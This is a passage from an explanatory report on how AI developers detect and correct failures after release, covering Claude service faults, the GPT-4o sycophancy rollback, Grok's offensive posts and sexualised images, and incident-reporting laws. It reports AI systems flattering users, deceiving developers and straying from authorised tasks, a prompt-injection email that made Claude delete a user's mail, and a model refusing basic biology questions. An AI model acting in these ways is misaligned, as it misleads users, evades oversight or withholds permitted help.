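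The privacy protections seem to work in ordinary use. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, but an automated check of 5,000 conversations found none in the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since studied how someone might still extract private information from Clio's output. Anthropic also gives up some privacy in the runs that matter most for safety. When it uses Clio to catch abusers, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

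Anthropic has also used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Clio usually groups conversations by what users ask for, so a model that starts giving worse answers to ordinary questions may not stand out. In its audit of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at the model's replies instead.

### Three faults in Claude, 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. They were right, and Anthropic took about a month to find the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

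| Fault | Began | Fixed | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code | 25 August | 2 September | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A hidden bug in Google's chip software sometimes made Claude overlook the likeliest next word | 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

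InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported that the worst hour was on 31 August. The 16% figure understates how many people had trouble. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

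Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, its engineers had tried the models themselves, and it had released changes to a small canary group first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between types of chip, which made the complaints look contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change it had made that day to how it spread requests across servers.

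Anthropic does not separately explain why the canary failed. A canary reveals only what the developer measures, and these measures were evidently too crude. Timing probably mattered too. The first fault initially affected fewer than one request in 100 and became serious 24 days later because of a seemingly unrelated change, so a comparison that ended in early August would have detected little.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live system. It added a check for unexpected characters and began work on tools for tracing users' complaints without exposing private conversations. InfoQ quoted a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code.

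Something similar happened in March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The bug got through code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took 15 days to fix it and credited users with making the fixes possible, but some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

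Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get, and plans to gradually introduce any change that might lower quality. These faults were in the tool, not the servers, so they do not show that the earlier repairs failed. But seven months after promising better detection, the company again relied on customers to tell it something was wrong.

User reports worked in both cases because programmers notice and complain when a tool gets worse. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusion may go unreported, because the user may be delighted with it.

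### Harms that leave no trace with the developer

If someone follows a model's bad advice about a medicine and falls ill after the conversation ends, the developer's records show only a polite exchange. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show what people do with Claude's answers or reliably identify what they intend. Someone can also split a harmful project between several companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless part.

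Developers cannot examine some conversations. Anthropic has agreed not to retain data from certain trusted organisations, and it excludes them from Clio even for safety investigations. If a developer recognises 5% of the incidents in conversations it can examine, and those conversations contain only 60% of all incidents, it recognises 3% overall. By the earlier formula, about 100 incidents would then occur before the third recognised one, instead of 60.

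Developers find it harder to monitor their models when other companies run them, but they can sometimes still measure problems. Anthropic, for example, worked out that the first fault of 2025 affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer cannot see any of its use.

These gaps matter most where a developer relies on monitoring instead of testing, as OpenAI largely does for manipulation such as election interference. Monitoring is reasonable for organised campaigns, which can leave a pattern of similar requests from many accounts, like the spam that Clio found. But a voter misled by a post on another site has no reason to complain to OpenAI, so monitoring will not show how persuasive the model is.

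### What outsiders notice

Outsiders can sometimes notice problems that the developer cannot. Researchers can deliberately look for flaws and report them privately, but this helps only if the developer acts, and the browser-extension flaw remained unfixed after several warnings. Journalists hear from people who would not submit a feedback form. Bloomberg reported the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview while the intruders still had access.

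Lawsuits are slower but can reveal a company's own records. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. If so, OpenAI's software detected the danger long before its staff recognised it.

None of these channels shows how often a problem occurs. Most cases probably go unreported, as with the side effects of medicines, and a lawsuit about one death cannot show how many others there were.

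### Reporting to governments

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
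- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack without human oversight, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

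The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which sets the deadlines for reporting.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
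| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European rules set a much lower threshold, since a single death can be enough whether or not anyone lost control of the model. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act concerning "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

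Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's narrower definition, in SB 53, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law's clause on loss of control applies only when somebody is hurt or killed. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

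Neither set of reporting deadlines limits how long a developer may take to notice an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors badly has less to report. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which helps a little. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

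### What developers promise to monitor

SB 53 also requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

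Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, although developers' main stated reason for learning from release is to find unexpected problems. Their frameworks concentrate on dangers already identified, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many also use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may well monitor more than it promises. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise little, because one that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a vague commitment is much harder to break.

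## Rollbacks and patches

Once a developer recognises a problem, the harm that follows depends on the developer's response time, which is how long it takes to stop the model from causing that harm. The provider of a hosted model can choose among several corrections that take anywhere from seconds to months, but the quick ones seldom remove the cause.

### What a provider can change

The times in this table are rough estimates, counted from the provider's decision to act.

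| Correction | Typical time | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Seconds to hours | Misuse by people the provider has identified | Work of customers banned by mistake |
| Edit the standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Tone, or a bad instruction | Behaviour on unrelated subjects |
| Limit or switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Harm that depends on the feature | Products built on it |
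| Switch to an earlier version | Hours to a day or two | Faults that came with the latest version | Improvements that came with it |
| Add a filter | Hours to weeks | Requests or answers that software can recognise | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The behaviour itself | Almost anything, since all the weights may change |

Banning users works when a few of them exploit a fault, as spammers did with GPT-3, but it doesn't help when a model harms people who use it innocently.

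The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes because the model's weights stay the same. But the model also keeps the habits it learned in training, so new instructions may weaken a habit without removing it.

Providers can also cap requests per hour, reduce how much text a model can take in, or switch off a tool such as web browsing. In February 2024, within days of launching Gemini's image generator, Google stopped it from drawing people because it had produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Shah (2026) recalled in *Ship It, Then Apologize* that the repair took months.

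To go back to an earlier version, the provider has to move a huge volume of traffic to different weights without interrupting the service. Filter changes vary more in speed. Staff can tighten an existing filter quickly, but Anthropic took up to 18 days to train a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 and settle matters with the government. Retraining the model is the slowest fix. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every two to three months.

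A provider can make a quick, partial correction while it prepares a thorough one. Suppose a fault causes 100 incidents an hour until a rollback is completed 24 hours later. With the rollback alone, there are 2,400 incidents. If the provider also edits the model's standing instructions after two hours, and this prevents 70% of later incidents, the total falls to 860, with 200 before the edit and 660 after it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, call limiting the damage "containment" and repairing the cause "remediation".

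### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o after an update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training behind the April update. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

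Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, probably made the problem worse because users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rulebook for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

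OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and edited the standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
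| Tuesday 29 April | Announced that free users had the old version back |

MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that paying users waited a little longer for the rollback. It therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about two to respond.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly count this as a success, because real use exposed a fault that several kinds of test had missed, and OpenAI reversed it in less than a week. The company concluded that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone.

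But the small user trial was also real use, and its results were misleading. People may enjoy flattery, so their approval is poor evidence that a model is good for them. OpenAI's internal testers came closest to spotting the problem, before launch. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process soon afterwards, and nothing suggests that it could not have done so earlier.

The rollout was also too fast. OpenAI gave the update to everyone within about a day, then spent two days watching how people used it. If it had stopped at 5% of users until Sunday, the other 95% would never have encountered the fault. However, a smaller group would have made fewer complaints, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users did not know to look for changes.

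OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a launch, even when user trials look good.
- Hands-on testers' judgement carries more weight.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback, in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to block launches seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Both are faults of behaviour, a kind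 of problem that had not been enough to stop the GPT-4o update.

### Grok, May and July 2025

Standing instructions are as easy to damage as to repair. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its instructions to require a particular answer on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked for a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported.

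xAI called the change unauthorised. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. This time the company began publishing Grok's instructions, and said it would stop employees from changing them without review and would monitor Grok around the clock.

The next failure came within eight weeks. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were now public, so outsiders could see what had changed, but publishing them had not prevented the failure.

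xAI's own explanation was different. It blamed a code update on 7 July, at about 11 in the evening, that had accidentally fed Grok a set of old, discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company removed the old code and restructured the system. Grok's replies on X are public, so anyone could read them and complain. A chatbot that says similar things in private conversations could easily go uncorrected for much longer.

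On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, editing the system prompt could only contain the problem, and a fix would have to wait for a new model.

By 15 July xAI was correcting the next version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company said it had "tweaked the prompts" again (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI could switch Grok off, but it could not remove everything people had written about Grok's earlier outburst, and those pages helped to cause the surname fault.

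### Why patches fail

Patches often cover only the reported example and leave the underlying fault in place. Suppose the reported wording accounts for 30% of harmful requests, and a patch blocks 99% of those. The patch then prevents just under 30% of the harm if people keep asking as they did before. But deliberate attackers try other wordings once they learn that one has stopped working, so the patch may hardly slow them down.

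Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 targets the single technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic does not expect any one safeguard to hold forever. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it thinks people will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it also requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days to help it study attacks.

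The GPT-4o rollback was similarly incomplete. It removed what the April update had added, but the older version also tended to flatter people. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that ten months later GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

A patch can also cause new faults, because every patch is a small release. The April update to GPT-4o and the change that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026 were both meant as improvements. A developer rushing to stop harm has less time than usual for testing. If a fault causes 100 incidents an hour, 600 will occur during six hours of testing. The test is worthwhile only if releasing the patch untested would, on average, do more harm than those 600 incidents.

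Rollbacks are usually safer than new patches because the developer already knows how the old version behaves in use. But the old version may not work well with software that has since changed. xAI said the July failure began when old instructions returned to a system no longer designed for them, which resembles an unintended rollback. OpenAI said the GPT-4o rollback took a full day partly because it wanted to avoid introducing new problems.

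### Customers who depend on the old version

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users were distraught. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and called it more than a tool. Within days Altman said OpenAI would bring the model back.

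Some paying subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. These reasons are hard to separate from the model's tendency to flatter users. A model that flatters people will probably have especially loyal users, and those most at risk from its flattery may protest most when it is withdrawn.

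OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. The company said only 0.1% of customers were still using it, which would be half a million people if it had 500 million customers. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the retirement as a response to the harm. OpenAI had wanted to retire the model since August, so the harm was probably not the only reason.

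Users put up little resistance when OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days. GPT-4o itself had been available for about 15 months when OpenAI first tried to remove it, and removing it took another six months. O'Brien and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 2023, when they worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once it was part of many customers' systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them.

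The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI has since announced it would remove o3 in August 2026 after 90 days' notice, and GPT-4.5 after 30 days' notice. Giving notice is considerate when a model is outdated, but if a model is dangerous, the provider needs the right to remove it without waiting, and customers need an alternative to switch to.

### Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier model being withdrawn after launch. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and disabled the model for everyone that day. A provider can therefore shut down a hosted model within hours, even one that, according to Anthropic, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

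Anthropic's other models stayed available as alternatives. But Shah pointed out that people had built work processes on Fable 5 within days, and that some companies suddenly had to replace systems they were already using. He argued that providers should design products so that switching them off does not strand the people who depend on them, and that they should not go straight from offering a product to a few people to offering it to everyone.

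The model that returned on 1 July was also less useful to some people. *Fable's Return and Fallout* described complaints that it refused basic biology questions. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 is weak evidence that developers will withdraw a model on their own judgement, because the company acted under a legal order that it thought mistaken. Anthropic argued that a narrow way round the safeguards did not justify a recall, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, but before release, so it did not risk disappointing customers who were already using the model.

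### A plan from 2023

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their plan for emergencies in which testing has failed and a dangerous model is already in use. It covers only models whose developer still controls access. They sorted corrections into five kinds: restricting who can use a model, how often, with which abilities and for what purposes, and shutting it down. The plan has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides which findings will trigger which correction, and says who may order it. Customers in fields such as healthcare arrange a fallback, which might be an older model or a human operator.
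2. **Monitoring.** Staff and software look for the triggers, discard false alarms and pass serious cases upwards.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts the authorities, contains the harm and then repairs the cause.
4. **Follow-up.** Testers, ideally including outsiders, check the repair before the model returns. The developer tells customers what happened and studies why its earlier checks failed.

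In one of their imagined emergencies, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When more than 3% of answers draw complaints, software automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By five in the morning, the security team has found signs of hacking. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without asking.

By late 2026 the leading developers had adopted some of this.

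| Step | What developers had done by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrict risky abilities to approved users | OpenAI and Anthropic did so for advanced cybersecurity work |
| Set triggers in advance | OpenAI had risk thresholds, which it applied mainly before release |
| Staff a response team at all hours | Anthropic announced one in June 2026 for reports of jailbreaks |
| Provide a fallback | Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 |
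| Alert the authorities | Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks, and some laws required reports of serious incidents |
| Review failures afterwards | OpenAI and Anthropic published several reviews |
| Agree on a common approach | Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others |

Developers have gone furthest in restricting access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, even though the company regarded sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

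Triggers for models already in use are less developed. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. This was a quick response to a threshold set in advance, but nobody outside the company was using Astra yet. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o affair mention no figure that would have started a rollback automatically, like the 3% in the imagined emergency.

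Anthropic's draft severity scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A shared scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was.

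The power to stop a model is harder to assess from outside. O'Brien and colleagues cite the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production. OpenAI's testers had no such power in April 2025. They could voice their unease, but others decided whether to launch. The company has since promised to give such judgements more weight, but it has not said that a tester can stop a launch.

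O'Brien and colleagues also warned that a company may lose customers to a less cautious rival when it withdraws a model, and that competition may tempt developers to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing them later. They suggested that companies could share the cost of withdrawals through a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, which would cover part of a member's losses.

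## Which harms can be undone

Rolling back a model stops it from doing more harm, but it doesn't repair the harm already done. In Anthropic's tests before the pilot of Claude in Chrome, an email disguised as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's emails. If that had happened to a customer, the answers to three questions would have decided how much of the damage anyone could undo:

1. Can anyone switch off the source? Anthropic could have disabled the extension within hours.
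2. Can anyone find the effects? The email service could probably have listed the deleted messages.
3. Can anyone restore the people affected, and at whose cost? Many email services keep deleted messages for about 30 days. Within that time the customer could have got everything back for an hour's work, and afterwards probably nothing.

Rolling back a model can prevent further harm, but it doesn't repair harm already done. The longer a problem goes undetected, the more people the model harms, and harm that was repairable in the first month may be permanent by the second.

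A harm is irreversible if it remains after its source is gone and no later repair or payment can undo it. Many harms are partly reversible, as the table shows for a hosted model.

| Harm | Can anyone switch off the source? | Can anyone find the effects? | Can anyone restore those affected, and who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that nobody has acted on | Yes | Yes, if the provider has kept the conversation | Yes. A correction costs the provider very little |
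| Bad code already in use | Yes, but the code keeps running | Usually, if the firm knows which code the model wrote | Mostly. The firm pays in engineers' time |
| Money lost to fraud | Yes, though the criminal can turn to another model | Yes, once the victim notices | Yes, if a bank stops the payment or somebody refunds it. Otherwise the victim pays |
| Leaked personal data | Yes | Partly. Records may show what leaked, but not who copied it | Partly. People can change a password but not a medical history |
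| A break-in through a flaw the model found | Yes, and the software's maker can fix the flaw | With difficulty, because intruders hide ways back in | Partly. The victim can pay to rebuild its systems but cannot recall stolen secrets |
| Intimate images made without consent | Yes | Public posts, yes. Saved copies, mostly not | Only in part. The person shown bears most of the cost |
| A delusion or dependence that use has deepened | Yes, but losing the model may do harm too | Often not, since the user may see no problem | Sometimes, with months of help from family and doctors |
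| A death | Yes, which protects other people | The death, yes. The model's part in it, often not | No |
| A copied model, or dangerous knowledge that has spread | No | No | No, and new victims may follow at any time |

The provider can switch off the source of the harm in every row except the last, which also covers models with published weights. Those rows include both a wrong answer and a death, so the public learns very little about how bad a fault could be from a developer's promise of a quick rollback.

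Whether a harm can be undone also depends on the setting. A coding mistake may lose an online shop a day's sales, but the same mistake in an insulin pump could kill someone.

Financial loss is the easiest serious harm to undo because an equal sum can replace the lost money, but someone still has to pay it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated content to suggest that a public figure had profited from an investment. If the Commission confirms its preliminary finding that Meta did too little, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine would not in itself repay anyone who lost money to the scams.

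### Grok's sexualised images

The images that Grok made around January 2026 are an unusually well-measured example of harm that a provider could stop but not undo. Anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and Grok posted the result publicly. In late December, users began asking it to undress real women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

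Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The journalists had AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

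The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online hate, estimated 65%, or just over three million. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children too. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Consent could not be established for either count, so both probably include some people who, like Musk, wanted the picture.

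Outsiders could have seen the problem early. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people wearing very little, and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. Grok probably made most of the 4.4 million images after that.

X knew about the problem by 5 January at the latest, when the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted the company and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement on the site and did not mention the images. X took its first step on 8 January, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. At the average rate for those nine days, Grok would have posted almost 1.5 million images in the three days after Ofcom's message,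 including about 600,000 sexualised images of women.

The first limit sharply reduced the number of images but still let paying users make them. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer let anyone edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X and xAI also promised to "geoblock" such requests, or refuse them in places where the images are illegal, as Futurism recorded. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

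Later checks found that the problem continued. In a test Reuters published in early February, nine of its reporters tried dozens of prompts after X had announced the new limits and still got sexualised images of people who had not consented, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In June, WIRED checked hundreds of public links to material made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, Social Media Today reported. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Because the links were public, xAI could have found them before WIRED did.

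Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Other authorities moved more slowly:

- Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- Canada's privacy regulator concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law, according to Mullick (2026), in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*.
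- Minnesota banned apps and websites that make such images from 1 August, and xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).
- Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. Both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon argues that offering it with such weak ones was itself unlawful, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explained. The courts have not yet decided either case.

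The European Commission is also still investigating X. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms have to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, so testers had reason to check Grok for this fault before release, and could have found it with one photo and a one-sentence prompt.

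X could have switched off the feature at any time. It could also list all the images posted publicly, because they came from a single account. But X cannot list the copies that people saved, and only xAI's records, if it kept them, would show what users made in private. Deleting a post also cannot undo the views it has already had. In January 2024, a post with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reportedly had more than 47 million views before X removed it.

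### The European ban

The EU has decided that correction afterwards cannot replace prevention when AI systems make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The outrage over Grok led EU lawmakers to agree on a ban in May, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that makes such material. In the European Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argued that "removing content after the harm is done" is "not nearly enough". The announcement gives the highest fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

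The AI Act ban may not cover everything Grok did. As quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. That may not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

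Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that on the day the ban took effect, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament could still reach nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites from the EU. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is far too short to judge the law, but the images people make before it is enforced will be just as hard to take back.

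### Small harms that add up

A harm that is easy to undo once may be very hard to undo many times. Suppose a website's staff have a 99% chance of removing any given copy of an image. If there are 100 copies, and each removal succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People can then make new copies from any that survive.

Repairs also take time, and faults can arrive faster than people can fix them. Suppose an AI coding tool adds 1,000 small flaws a day to a company's software and the engineers can fix 800. After 100 days, 20,000 flaws are waiting to be fixed. If the company then switches the tool off, the engineers need another 25 days to catch up, and attackers can use the remaining flaws in the meantime. The partners in the Mythos preview had a similar problem with older flaws, because the model found them faster than people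 could patch them.

Wrong answers can build up too. A single one is easy to correct, but people paste answers into web pages and others repeat them, until nobody can trace every copy. AI systems also search those pages and can repeat what they find. Grok, for example, found the "MechaHitler" meme online and gave it as its surname.

A developer that judges each incident separately may never see a reason to act, since each one is minor. It has to add up the incidents that share a cause or affect the same person. One altered photo may be a nasty joke, but a woman who gets a new one every day may leave the site for good.

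### Compensation and restoration

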